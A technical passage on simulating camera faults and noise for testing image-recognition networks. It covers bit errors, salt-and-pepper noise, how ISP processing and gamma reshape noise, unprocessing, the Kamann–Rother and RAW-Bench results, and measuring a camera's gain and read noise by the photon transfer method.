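| 8 | 0.091 | 0.186 | 0.233 |
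| 12 | 0.092 | 0.187 | 0.232 |

The detector did better with 4 logarithmic bits than with 12 linear ones, so most of its performance loss on linear images does not come from rounding. Linear images are too dark for a network trained on finished photographs. Above 6 bits, extra precision made almost no difference in any column that includes the logarithm. A test of bit depth on raw images should therefore keep the brightness curve fixed, or it will mix the effect of the curve with that of bit depth. The labels came from a related detector run on the finished versions, which may have favoured finished images slightly.

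Published bit counts can also be ambiguous. In *Dataset Color Quantization* (2026), two bits means a palette of four colours, whereas two bits per channel would allow 64. A ResNet-18 trained on four-colour images reached 89.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5% in full colour. With only two colours per image, newer and generally better networks can do worse than older ones. *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors and Beyond* (2022) reports 11.3% accuracy for AlexNet on one such test, 10.2% for VGG16 and 6.2% for ResNet-18.

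### Salt-and-pepper noise

Faults affect few values but can change them completely. The usual test replaces a share $p$ of the values, setting each to black or white with equal probability. For an original value $x$, the mean squared error is $\frac{p}{2}\left(x^2 + (255-x)^2\right)$, or about 16,256$p$ at mid-grey. It is twice as large in pure black or pure white areas, where half the replacements change nothing and the rest change the value by 255.

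ImageNet-C uses $p = 0.03$ at severity 1 and $p = 0.27$ at severity 5, which give root mean square errors of 22 and 66 DN at mid-grey. It treats the three colour channels separately, so about 9% of pixels have at least one wrong channel at severity 1 and about 61% at severity 5. No manufacturer would sell a camera with even 3% defective pixels, which is 30,000 on a one-megapixel sensor.

Salt-and-pepper noise turns some values black or white but leaves the rest exactly right, so simple processing can repair most of the damage. A 3-by-3 median filter replaces each value with the middle one of the nine values around it. In an even area at severity 5, it fails only if at least five of the nine are black or at least five are white, which happens for about 0.7% of values. The filter also blurs fine detail. In *Feature Squeezing*, it lowered MobileNet's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from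 69.7% to 62.1%. A camera can avoid most of this loss by replacing only the pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours. A network that fails under salt-and-pepper noise may therefore work well with a camera that makes this correction.

Users of the salt-and-pepper noise test often treat it as a model of several physical faults at once. Cohen and Gilmore describe it as a model of dead pixels and bit errors. These faults differ from each other, and the noise matches neither very well.

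### Bit errors

Suppose that each of the eight bits of a value flips independently with a small probability $p$. Flipping bit $k$, counted from 0, changes the value by $2^k$ and its square error is $4^k$. On average, the mean squared error is

$$p\,(1 + 4 + 16 + \dots + 4^7) = \frac{4^8 - 1}{3}\,p = 21{,}845\,p \text{ DN}^2.$$

The top bit contributes 16,384 of the 21,845, or three quarters, and each lower bit contributes a quarter as much as the one above it.

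A flipped top bit moves the value by 128, so 200 becomes 72 and 100 becomes 228. It produces black only if the value was exactly 128, and white only if it was 127. Flipped pixels in a mid-grey area look like salt-and-pepper noise, but those in a black area turn mid-grey instead of white. A flip in one of the four lowest bits changes the value by at most 8 DN and is hard to see.

Averaged over all pixel values, salt-and-pepper noise has a mean squared error of about 21,700$p$, nearly the same as bit errors at the same $p$. The two tests distribute this error differently, so a network could respond quite differently to them. At $p = 0.03$, salt-and-pepper noise replaces 3% of the values, while bit errors change 22% of them, mostly by small amounts.

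Real error rates are also far lower. If one bit in a million flips, a one-megapixel colour image with 24 million bits contains about 24 errors, about three of them in the top bit of a colour value. A simulation should flip individual bits of the stored integers at the stage where the fault occurs. In a 12-bit raw image, flipping the top bit changes the value by 2,048, and the camera's later processing can either correct the pixel as defective or spread the error to neighbouring pixels.

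Some hardware faults affect the same bit in every pixel. If the wire for the top bit of an 8-bit parallel connection breaks and always reads 0, all values from 128 upwards fall by 128 and the rest stay correct. Bright areas then look darker, with sharp false edges wherever the brightness crosses mid-grey, a pattern that random noise does not produce at any level.

### Damage in compressed images and video

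A single wrong bit in a compressed image file usually damages many pixels. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the spatial frequencies of each block in codes of varying length. After a wrong bit, the decoder may start reading the next code in the wrong place and misread everything that follows. It also calculates each block's average brightness from that of the previous block, so an error in one block carries over to later ones. The damage can continue to the end of the image unless the file contains restart markers, where the decoder starts afresh.

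In compressed video, a transmission error in one frame can spread to others, because most frames contain only changes from other frames. If the encoder sends a complete frame every two seconds at 30 frames per second, one error can affect up to 60 frames.

Data networks usually turn bit errors into larger losses, because the receiver discards any packet whose checksum does not match. Suppose a camera compresses an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to a twentieth of its size and sends it in packets of 1,500 bytes. The image then fills about 207 packets, each describing about 10,000 pixels, so one wrong bit can remove a patch the size of a pedestrian. If the system requests the packet again, the image arrives intact but late.

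When data is lost in transmission, many decoders fill the missing area by copying it from the previous frame. The picture then looks clean but is partly out of date, so a pedestrian may appear where he was a moment earlier. A noise test would not reveal this error, because the copying adds no noise.

Wen and colleagues' benchmark includes packet loss, at five severity levels, as a separate corruption from salt-and-pepper noise, which it also includes. This is better than using one corruption to represent both. An engineer testing a particular product can go further by compressing the test images with the product's own encoder, deleting packets and decoding the rest with its decoder, so that the test includes how the system conceals lost data.

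### Dead and hot pixels

A dead pixel responds weakly to light or not at all. Like a hot pixel, it stays in the same place in every picture. The ISP can fill in only the defects that are on its list or that the camera detects as outliers in each frame. A list made at the factory omits pixels that fail later, unless the camera updates it.

As with differences in sensitivity, a test should use one fixed map of defective pixels per simulated camera, applied to the raw images. Dead pixels need low or zero sensitivity. Hot pixels need an extra dark signal that depends on temperature and exposure time. The same hot pixel can be invisible on a cold morning and white on a hot night, so setting it to 255 in every image would exaggerate the fault. Because each pixel of the sensor measures only one colour, the defect should be applied to that colour alone, before the camera interpolates the others.

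The fixed position of defective pixels matters a lot for systems that combine frames. For example, a system might take the median of each pixel over five frames of a static scene. If a test redraws salt-and-pepper noise with $p = 0.03$ for every frame, the median is wrongly black or white only when the same extreme occurs in at least three frames, which happens to about 65 values in a million. With fixed defects at the same rate, all 30,000 per million remain. A tracker could also mistake a fixed bright dot for a distant light that follows the vehicle.

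For networks that process single images, a fixed map of defective pixels matters mainly if objects tend to appear in particular parts of the image. Distant pedestrians in a driving camera usually occupy a few rows near the horizon, so a cluster of defects there would do more harm than the same cluster in the sky.

### Choosing a test for each fault

| Cause | Suitable test | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
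| Converter with few bits | Round the raw values after adding the sensor's noise | Adding uniform noise, which leaves out the bands |
| Overexposure | Increase the light, draw the noise, then clip | Adding noise to areas that are already white |
| Bit errors in memory or an uncompressed link | Flip individual bits of the stored integers | Replacing values with black and white |
| Damaged or lost compressed data | Encode, delete or alter packets, decode | Changing single pixels |
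| Dead and hot pixels | One fixed map per camera, applied to raw images | Drawing new positions for every frame |

Salt-and-pepper noise remains a useful quick check of whether a few extreme values can mislead a network. It is most informative at replacement rates well below 3%, tested both with and without the camera's defect correction.

Transmission faults are so rare that an average score at the real fault rate would hide their effect. If a link damages one frame in 10,000 and the network's accuracy on damaged frames drops by 50 percentage points, the average falls by only 0.005 points. An engineer should therefore measure accuracy on damaged frames separately and report it next to the fault rate.

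## What image processing does to the noise

In a raw image, each pixel's noise is nearly independent of its neighbours', and its variance follows the Poisson-Gaussian model. The image signal processor (ISP) then amplifies the noise in some places, smooths it in others and spreads it across pixels and colours, so neither property holds in the finished image. Most noise tests nevertheless add independent noise to finished images, which leaves out the ISP's effects on noise.

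### The effect of each step

The table shows how simple versions of each step change noise that starts out independent and equally strong everywhere. A correlation of 1 means that two errors always rise and fall together, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that they tend to go in opposite directions.

| Step | Strength of the noise | Correlation between neighbouring pixels | Correlation between colours |
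|---|---|---|---|
| White balance (red gain of 2) | ×2 in red | 0 | 0 |
| Demosaicing (bilinear) | ×0.79 in green, ×0.75 in red and blue | 0.5 in green, 0.71 in red and blue | 0 |
| Colour correction (matrix below) | ×1.5 to ×1.7 | 0 | As low as −0.43 |
| Denoising (3-by-3 average) | ×0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Gamma encoding | Depends on brightness | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Sharpening (with a 3-by-3 average) | ×1.9 | −0.10 | 0 |
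| JPEG compression | Weak noise mostly disappears | Patterns up to 8 pixels wide | Positive |

White balance multiplies a channel's signal and noise by the same gain, so the channel's SNR doesn't change. However, the channels that need the most gain collected the least light. *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising* (Brooks et al., 2019) gives gains of 1.9 to 2.4 for red and 1.5 to 1.9 for blue in a set of photographs from four consumer cameras. If light from a grey wall releases 1,000 photoelectrons in a green pixel and the red gain is 2, a red pixel collects 500. Its shot noise is 4.5% of the signal, compared with 3.2% in green.

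Bilinear demosaicing fills in a missing green value with the average of its four green neighbours. This halves the noise of the interpolated pixels and leaves that of the measured pixels unchanged. It also correlates the noise of neighbouring pixels, because each interpolated value contains a quarter of each measured value next to it. The correlation is higher in red and blue because the sensor measures each of those colours at only one pixel in four.

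Each pixel now looks less noisy, but a network that averages over an area does not benefit. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels contains only about 25 measured red values. If each has an error of 4 DN, the average over the patch has an error of about 0.8 DN. Independent noise with the same visible strength (3 DN) would leave an error of only 0.3 DN, so a test that adds independent noise is too easy, as it also is when the real noise is coarse speckle. More advanced demosaicing methods use green to help fill in red and blue, which also copies some of the green noise into those colours.

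Colour correction converts the sensor's colours to those of a display by mixing the three channels. For example, the new values might be 1.6R − 0.4G − 0.2B for red, −0.3R + 1.5G − 0.2B for green and −0.5G + 1.5B for blue. The coefficients in each formula add to 1, so grey stays grey. The noise in red grows by a factor of √(1.6² + 0.4² + 0.2²), or 1.66. A positive error in the old green value raises the new green and lowers the new red and blue, which produces a green speck, and a negative error produces a magenta one.

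Denoising makes the noise weaker and smoother. After a 3-by-3 average, two adjacent pixels share six of their nine inputs, so their noise has a correlation of 0.67. Real denoisers smooth flat areas and are designed to preserve edges, so the remaining noise depends on the scene. A plain wall may have faint blotches while foliage keeps most of its grain. Many cameras also smooth colour more than brightness, because coloured specks are more noticeable. The remaining noise is then mostly grey, with nearly the same error in all three channels. Most noise tests draw a separate error for each channel, which produces coloured noise instead.

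Sharpening increases each pixel's difference from the local average. Much of that difference is noise, so sharpening restores some of the noise the denoiser removed. If the camera sharpens only brightness, it adds the same error to all three colour channels.

JPEG compression converts the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, then rounds the strength of every spatial frequency in each 8-by-8 block. If the rounding step for a frequency is 20 and an evenly lit block has noise of 4 DN, the noise at that frequency is rounded to zero unless it exceeds 10, or 2.5 standard deviations. It exceeds 10 only 1.2% of the time. With noise of 10 DN, it does so 32% of the time. Noise just above 10 is rounded up to 20, which adds a wave of about 2.5 DN to the whole block. JPEG usually stores colour at lower resolution and rounds it more coarsely, so fine colour noise disappears first.

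In *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline*, Lin, Morris and colleagues (2025) count spatially correlated noise among the main defects of finished images and often attribute it to compression. Their simulator generates read, shot, quantisation, banding and periodic noise, which includes stripes and repeating patterns but not the blotches that denoising and compression leave.

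### Why gamma encoding changes the noise model

Let $x$ be the light at a pixel as a fraction of white and $y = x^{1/2.2}$ the gamma-encoded value. A small error in $x$ becomes an error in $y$ that is larger or smaller by the slope of the curve, so

$$\sigma_y \approx \frac{dy}{dx}\,\sigma_x = \frac{1}{2.2}\,x^{-0.545}\,\sigma_x.$$

Shot noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma_x = \sqrt{ax}$. Substituting this gives

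$$\sigma_y \approx \frac{\sqrt{a}}{2.2}\,x^{-0.045}.$$

The exponent is so close to zero that shot noise barely depends on brightness. At 1% of the light, it is only 23% stronger than at white. Read noise is constant in the raw image, so after processing it scales as $x^{-0.545}$ and is 12 times as strong at 1% of the light as at white.

The table applies this to a camera that collects 1,000 photoelectrons at white and has 5 electrons of read noise. The last column shows Poisson noise added directly to the finished image, with its strength set to match the camera's total noise at mid-grey.

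| Light (% of white) | Finished pixel value | Shot noise (DN) | Read noise (DN) | Total (DN) | Poisson noise added directly (DN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 255 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 22 | 128 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 65 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 43 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

Shot noise added directly to a finished image, as in ImageNet-C, therefore varies with brightness in the wrong way. It is more than 50% too strong in white areas and only slightly more than a third as strong as it should be in the shadows. Constant Gaussian noise, although known as a model of read noise, is closer to the shot noise in a finished photograph.

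The slope of the curve gives a good estimate of the noise after processing only when the noise is small compared with the signal. When a pixel collects only a few photoelectrons, the curvature also skews the noise, and a simulation is safer than the formula.

A tone curve changes the pattern again. Brooks and colleagues assume an S-shaped curve, $3y^2 - 2y^3$, applied after gamma encoding. Its slope is 1.5 at mid-grey, which strengthens noise there, and below 1 in the darkest and brightest fifths of the scale, which weakens it. Some cameras also brighten dark regions of a picture separately. Two pixels with the same finished value can then have quite different noise, so no formula based on the finished value alone can reproduce it.

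### Adding the noise before the processing

A more faithful test adds the noise to an approximate raw image and then reprocesses it, as Cui, Qi and colleagues did for their night-time training images. Brooks and colleagues call the conversion back to a raw image "unprocessing". They developed it to train denoisers, but the same steps work for a robustness test:

1. Undo the tone curve.
2. Raise the values to the power 2.2, which makes them roughly proportional to the light.
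3. Multiply by the inverse of the colour-correction matrix.
4. Divide by the white-balance gains and by any overall digital gain.
5. Keep one colour value per pixel, in the pattern of the sensor's filters, and discard the other two.
6. Add shot noise and read noise, then round and clip.
7. Apply white balance, demosaicing, colour correction, gamma encoding and the tone curve.

If the real camera denoises, sharpens or compresses its pictures, the last step should do the same. Otherwise the noise reaching the network is too strong and too fine-grained. An engineer should also run every image through the procedure without adding noise and use the result as the clean baseline, because demosaicing alone blurs fine detail.

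The noise parameters should come from measurements of the camera, but published ranges give some idea of realistic strengths. Brooks and colleagues sampled the shot-noise slope $a$ between 0.0001 and 0.012, on a scale where white is 1, to match the four consumer cameras at high sensitivity settings. These slopes correspond to 10,000 and 83 photoelectrons at white, respectively. ImageNet-C's mildest shot noise nominally corresponds to 60 photoelectrons, so it is slightly stronger than the noisiest of these settings.

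### What unprocessing cannot recover

Clipped highlights cannot be recovered, and dividing by the gain to simulate raw data adds another error. With a gain of 2, a saturated red value becomes half of full scale, so the simulated raw image contains almost no saturated pixels. Brooks and colleagues divide normally up to 0.9 of full scale, then gradually weaken the division above that so that 1 stays 1. With the same gain, 0.95 becomes 0.59 instead of 0.475. This keeps some pixels saturated but does not restore the scene's true brightness.

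Brooks and colleagues also have to guess the camera's settings, because a photograph from the internet rarely comes with its colour matrix, white-balance gains or tone curve. They draw the gains at random from realistic ranges and mix the matrices of four known cameras. They do not try to undo tone mapping that varies across the picture. An engineer testing a known camera can avoid much of this guesswork by using its actual settings.

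Texture removed by a denoiser or JPEG compression cannot be recovered. Rounding to 8 bits loses information mainly in the highlights, where one 8-bit step corresponds to 0.9% of the maximum light, or about 35 steps of a 12-bit raw image.

Noise already in the source image survives the inversion as if it were part of the scene. If a photograph has 2 DN of noise at mid-grey and the program adds the equivalent of 4.1 DN, the total is 4.6 DN. *Rawgment*'s method of adding only the missing variance is hard to apply because processing has made the old noise blotchy, and its variance no longer follows a simple formula. Brooks and colleagues instead blur the source images slightly and halve their size. The blur reduces noise that is independent between pixels to about 28% of its strength but has less effect on wide blotches. It also removes fine detail, so it is unsuitable for a test on small or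 distant objects.

Brooks and colleagues measured the benefit of unprocessing by training variants of one denoising network and testing them on 50 real noisy raw photographs. After conversion to finished images, the full method reached a PSNR of 40.35 dB, compared with 39.02 dB without unprocessing. Leaving out only the inverse colour correction and gains lowered the PSNR by 0.65 dB, while leaving out the inverse gamma and tone curves lowered it by 0.12 dB. Every variant added its noise to values that the network treated as raw, and the test photographs were raw too, so the comparison measures how much realistic picture content helps a denoiser. It does not measure the error from adding noise after gamma encoding, so the small 0.12 dB drop does not contradict the importance of gamma for noise.

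For networks that did not receive the noise level as an input, replacing signal-dependent noise with constant Gaussian noise lowered the PSNR from 39.81 to 38.65 dB.

### An early attempt at camera-like noise for finished images

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, found ImageNet-C's corruptions lacking in realism and added a noise model of their own. For a pixel value $\Phi_c$ between 0 and 1 in colour channel $c$, the noisy value is

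$$I_c = \log_2\left(2^{\Phi_c} + w_s\,(N_{lum} + N_{chrom,c})\right).$$

Both random terms are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $w_s$ sets the severity. All three colours share the brightness error $N_{lum}$, but each has its own colour error $N_{chrom,c}$, so the errors of any two colours have a correlation of 0.5 before the logarithm.

The slope of the logarithm makes the noise twice as strong in black areas as in white ones. Noise in a finished image should be stronger in dark areas, and the size of the difference is plausible. At a pixel value of 43, the formula gives about 1.8 times the noise at white, the same ratio as the camera in the gamma example. However, $2^\Phi$ runs from 1 at black to 2 at white, so it isn't proportional to the light, although Kamann and Rother describe the noise as added in linear colour space. The noise is also independent between neighbouring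 pixels.

They trained segmentation networks on clean images of German streets from the Cityscapes dataset and tested them on its 500 validation images. The table gives the mIoU in percent, with noise scores averaged over the first three severity levels because stronger noise left too little to compare. The first six rows are versions of the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ that differ in their backbone, the part that extracts features from the image.

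| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Impulse | Shot | Speckle | Kamann and Rother's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 16.6 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 13.2 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Xception-41 | 77.8 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 21.6 | 43.7 | 48.6 |
| Xception-65 | 78.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 19.8 | 42.4 | 46.5 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 19.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
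| ICNet | 65.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 27.9 | 29.7 |
| FCN8s-VGG16 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 18.4 | 32.7 | 35.4 |
| ResNet-38 | 77.5 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 18.2 | 38.3 | 35.9 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 34.2 | 32.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 24.7 | 29.7 |

With Xception-71, the mIoU fell from 78.6 to 14.9 under Gaussian noise but only to 50.2 under the more camera-like model. The noises differed in strength, so these results don't show that networks tolerate realistic noise better. Kamann and Rother list the average SNR at each level, and its mean over the first three levels is 10.0 for Gaussian noise, 10.7 for shot noise, 13.8 for speckle and 17.8 for their own model. They print no unit, but the values fit decibels. If so, the Gaussian noise had about 2.5 times the standard deviation of their model's noise. The third level of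 their noise (14.4) was about as strong as the first level of shot noise (14.2), so a fair comparison would pair those two levels.

Comparisons within a column are safer because every network received the same noise. GSCNN had the best score on clean images and the worst under Gaussian noise. DilatedNet scored slightly higher than Xception-71 under Gaussian noise but nearly 15 points lower under Kamann and Rother's model, so the choice of noise can change which network looks more robust.

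Changes to a single network also affected its scores on clean and noisy images differently. DeepLabv3+ uses atrous convolutions, filters that skip pixels to cover a wider area. Replacing them with ordinary convolutions in the Xception-71 version lowered the clean score by 0.7 points but cut the score under Gaussian noise from 14.9 to 7.7. Another variant, with a component that an automated search had optimised for clean images, raised the clean score to 78.8 but lowered the Gaussian score to 7.3.

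The same severity level can also produce different SNRs on different datasets. The first level of Gaussian noise had an SNR of 13.2 on Cityscapes and 18.6 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. On PASCAL VOC, Xception-71 scored 76.7 on clean images and still reached 56.6 under Gaussian noise.

The study was early in showing that a noise model for processed images should make the noise stronger in the shadows and partly correlated between colour channels. It tested networks from 2019 or earlier, so its scores are little evidence of how current networks would perform.

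### RAW-Bench: corruptions in raw images

A test that starts from real raw photographs does not need unprocessing. *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) introduced *RAW-Bench*, which applies 17 corruptions to raw images, including low light, weather, blur, sensor noise, damaged pixels and a change of camera. The object detection images come from a Nikon D3200 (2,129 for training and 2,130 for testing), and the segmentation images come from an iPhone XS Max (806 for training and 347 for testing). The benchmark leaves out ISP faults, such as a wrong white balance.

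The sensor noise is a Gaussian with the Poisson-Gaussian variance, plus uniform quantisation noise for a 12-bit converter. The printed formula needs two corrections before reuse. It counts the signal twice, and it gives the quantisation error a range of ±1/24 of full scale instead of the correct 12-bit range of ±1/8,192. The low-light corruption reduces the light to between 5% and 40%, then adds shot and read noise.

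The table gives the scores of networks that received raw images with no processing beyond demosaicing. The detector was RetinaNet with a ResNet-18 backbone, scored by mAP, and the segmentation network was the smallest SegFormer, scored by mIoU. The augmented training randomly changed the brightness and colour of the clean images or added blur and constant Gaussian noise.

| Task | Training images | Clean test | Sensor noise | Low light |
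|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Clean | 87.7 | 82.9 | 74.9 |
| Detection | Clean, augmented | 87.1 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| Detection | Same corruption as the test | – | 86.2 | 80.3 |
| Segmentation | Clean | 57.6 | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| Segmentation | Clean, augmented | 56.5 | 50.6 | 48.1 |
| Segmentation | Same corruption as the test | – | 50.5 | 51.3 |

After training on clean images, the detector lost about 5 points under sensor noise and the segmentation network lost about 25. The two tests differ in camera, scenes and network as well as task, so the gap does not show that segmentation is generally more sensitive. Adding Gaussian noise of constant strength to the training images recovered most of the loss in both tests. The test noise varied with brightness, which suggests that the exact form of the training noise mattered little here.

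Cui, Yang and Harada also put their own trainable processing stage, RAW-Adapter, in front of the networks. It includes a denoising filter that adjusts to each image, but it was trained only on clean images, so the filter had no noise to learn to remove. RAW-Adapter gave no advantage under sensor noise, with scores of 82.9 for detection and 30.7 for segmentation.

Other experiments passed the noisy raw images through different ISPs and trained a network on each result. The processing made little difference to detection with ResNet-18, where all scores under sensor noise were between 85.5 and 86.8. For segmentation with a larger SegFormer, raw images scored 58.9, a conventional ISP 55.9, and two learned ISPs 56.3 and 53.4. But with the smallest SegFormer, the conventional ISP scored slightly higher than raw images (51.9 against 50.5). These results are too mixed to show whether processing makes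 noise easier or harder to handle for a network trained on it.

The larger SegFormer's clean scores are also a doubtful baseline. It scored 60.1 on clean raw images, but 65.9 on overexposed raw images and 66.0 on raw images with darkened corners. Neither corruption should make segmentation easier, so the training runs probably differed in more than the corruption. Comparing the scores under sensor noise with each other is therefore more reliable than comparing them with the clean scores.

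## Measuring a camera and building a matched test

An engineer can measure a camera's gain and read noise with a lens cap, an evenly lit wall and a few dozen raw frames. The engineer can then use these values to simulate noise for the conditions in which the camera will work, instead of relying on a benchmark's arbitrary severity levels. The measurements can also reveal that the camera processes its raw files before saving them.

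### The photon transfer method

The usual procedure is the photon transfer method, which EMVA (2005) included in the first release of its camera standard. Release 4.0 appeared on 21 June 2021, according to Jaehne's *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, and consists of two documents. The "Linear" document covers cameras whose raw values are proportional to the light, and the "General" document covers cameras with other response curves or without raw data.

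For linear cameras, the method uses the Poisson-Gaussian model's straight line between signal and variance:

1. Cover the lens and record two or more dark frames. Their mean is the black level.
2. Point the camera at an evenly lit surface, out of focus, and record two frames with identical settings.
3. Repeat step 2 at several light levels, from nearly black to just below saturation. If the exposure time changes too, record new dark frames for each time.
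4. For each pair, average the frames and subtract the black level to get the signal. Then subtract one frame from the other, calculate the variance of the difference and halve it.
5. Plot this variance against the signal and fit a straight line. The slope is the system gain $K$, and the intercept is the variance present in darkness.

The subtraction in step 4 removes fixed patterns, because each pixel has the same offset and sensitivity in both frames. It leaves the difference of two independent random errors, which has twice the variance of one. Without the subtraction, a 1% spread in sensitivity would add 16 DN² to the variance at a signal of 400 DN. This extra variance grows with the square of the signal, so it would also bend the line.

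The procedure does not require a laboratory. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, calibrated two iPhone 11 Pro cameras and two Sony cameras outdoors on clear days, using a poster board on a sheltered, north-facing wall. They focused at infinity to blur the board's texture and analysed the most uniform 512 by 512 pixel area near the centre of the frame. They discarded frames with a mean below 2% or above 98% of full scale because clipping reduces the variance at those levels. For the dark frames, they placed each camera face down in a black pouch inside a sealed box.

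Konnik and Welsh covered all brightness levels at once by taking 64 frames of a smooth gradient from black to white. They then calculated each pixel's standard deviation over time. Their curve showed irregularities at signals of about 1,100 and 2,000 DN, which a handful of separate exposures could have missed.

### A worked example

Suppose the halved variance is 10.17 DN² at a signal of 100 DN and 40.17 DN² at 400 DN. The slope is

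$$K = \frac{40.17 - 10.17}{400 - 100} = 0.1 \text{ DN/e-}.$$

The intercept is 10.17 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.17 DN². About half of this is quantisation noise, which has a variance of 1/12 ≈ 0.083 DN². Subtracting it leaves 0.087 DN², whose square root is 0.29 DN. Dividing by $K$ gives a read noise of about 3 electrons.

If each DN represents 10 photoelectrons, a signal of 100 DN is 1,000 photoelectrons. Dividing that count by the number of photons, measured with a calibrated light meter, gives the quantum efficiency. A noise test needs the quantum efficiency only if it specifies the light in physical units.

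The gain in this example is far more certain than the read noise. A variance estimated from $N$ Gaussian values has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/N}$, or 0.28% for 512 by 512 pixels. This causes an error of 0.4% in $K$ and 0.05 DN² in the intercept, so the read noise could easily be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7 electrons. Bright frames are a poor way to measure read noise because shot noise makes up nearly all of their variance.

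Dark frames measure the intercept directly, but rounding distorts the result in this example. Rounding error behaves like independent noise only if the read noise is at least half a DN, and here it is 0.3 DN. The same calculation therefore gives 1.1 electrons when the black level is exactly a whole number (a stored variance of 0.096 DN²) and 4.1 electrons when it lies halfway between two whole numbers (0.25 DN²), although the true read noise is 3 electrons. Differences in offset between pixels average out some of this error. Measuring at a higher gain is more reliable, because at 0.4 DN per electron the read noise is 1.2 DN.

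### Repeating the measurement over gain and temperature

The values of $K$ and read noise apply to one gain setting, so the engineer has to repeat the measurement at others. Zou and Fu assume that $K$ is proportional to the camera's ISO setting and that the logarithms of read noise and row noise increase linearly with the logarithm of $K$. Measurements of a Canon camera fitted these lines well. If the engineer's camera fits them too, four or five gain settings are enough and the engineer can interpolate the rest.

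The slope of the line determines how read noise changes with gain. If read noise in digital numbers grows as $K^{0.8}$, raising the gain sixteenfold multiplies it by 9.2, so read noise in electrons falls to 57% of its earlier value. A simulation that keeps read noise in electrons constant would make high-gain pictures too noisy.

Measuring the effect of temperature takes less work. If only dark current depends on temperature, as EMVA assumes, the engineer can skip the bright frames and record dark frames at each temperature and exposure time. Wischow and colleagues similarly collected read noise and dark-current noise at about 600 combinations of settings on two cameras. They generated the shot noise in software because its distribution is already known.

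### Data sheets

A data sheet is the quickest source of parameters. Konnik and Welsh simulated a CMOS sensor from its manufacturer's specifications and compared the result with the real device. The measured spread in sensitivity was 0.52%, close to the specified 0.50%. But the real sensor was noisier than the simulated one at short exposures, and its response was less linear. The manufacturer later said that the sensor had a low-grade converter with a linearity error of about 4%. After Konnik and Welsh added non-linearity to the simulation, the simulated variance curve came closer to the real one.

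Some manufacturers do not publish their cameras' noise parameters. Wischow and colleagues looked into more cameras, including a Huawei phone, but eventually manufacturers would share parameters only under a non-disclosure agreement. Data sheets are useful for choosing a plausible range of noise strengths, but a test based only on a data sheet is not matched to the camera.

### Noise profiles in raw files

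Many raw files contain a noise profile. In Adobe's DNG format, it consists of one or more pairs of numbers, each containing the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ of the Poisson-Gaussian model. The profile does not include the ISO setting, so the engineer has to collect files at several settings to see how the noise changes with ISO.

Bhatt and Kaiser found that Adobe's profiles for the two Sony cameras agreed well with their own calibration. The iPhone profiles did not make physical sense, because the slope levelled off at high ISO settings when it should have kept rising. An iPhone 15 Pro's profile had the same fault, and so did Bhatt and Kaiser's own flat-field calibration of the iPhone 11 Pro.

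They found the cause by comparing calibration frames with pictures of textured scenes taken at the same settings. Flat areas in the textured pictures were clearly noisy, while the evenly lit calibration frames were smooth. The phone was apparently removing noise from raw images whenever the scene contained no detail, so calibrating on a blank wall measured the noise left after this smoothing.

To correct for it, Bhatt and Kaiser used textured pictures at two middle ISO settings and fitted $a = k \cdot \text{ISO}^m$ for each colour channel. A curve with two constants passes exactly through any two points, so the fit is no evidence that the formula holds at other settings. They also made the iPhone simulation more realistic by replacing its Gaussian read noise with real dark frames. Dark frames gave no measurable improvement for the Sony cameras.

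They tested the result by denoising and measured it by PSNR, which compares an image with a clean reference. For 8-bit images,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}} \text{ dB},$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. A root mean square error of 25.5 DN gives 20 dB, and an error of 2.55 DN gives 40 dB.

Bhatt and Kaiser applied one existing denoising network to three versions of the same scenes, with real noise, noise from the raw-file profile and noise from their own model. If simulated noise is realistic, images with it should have about the same PSNR after denoising as images with real noise. The gap columns show how far the PSNR for simulated noise was above the PSNR for real noise.

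| Camera | PSNR with real noise (dB) | Gap with raw-file profile (dB) | Gap with calibrated model (dB) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, main | 25.91 | 5.33 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| iPhone 11 Pro, telephoto | 27.48 | 3.73 | 1.73 | 53.6% |
| Sony RX100 IV | 32.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 19.4% |
| Sony A7R III | 36.59 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 3.7% |

Calibration cut the gap by 54 to 64% on the iPhones but made little difference on the Sony cameras, whose profiles were already good. All the simulated noise was easier to remove than real noise. On the main iPhone camera, the remaining gap was 1.89 dB, so real noise left about 55% more squared error than the calibrated model's noise.

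Some of that gap may not come from noise. A real noisy picture and its clean reference are separate photographs, which can differ slightly in position or brightness, whereas a simulated pair is perfectly aligned. But the improvement could be smaller on new scenes, because the evaluation used the same six scenes as the tuning.

### Noise learned from photographs

For finished images, the engineer also needs to know how the ISP changes the noise, which manufacturers rarely disclose. A learned noise generator doesn't require this information because it learns to reproduce the noise from pairs of noisy and clean finished photographs.

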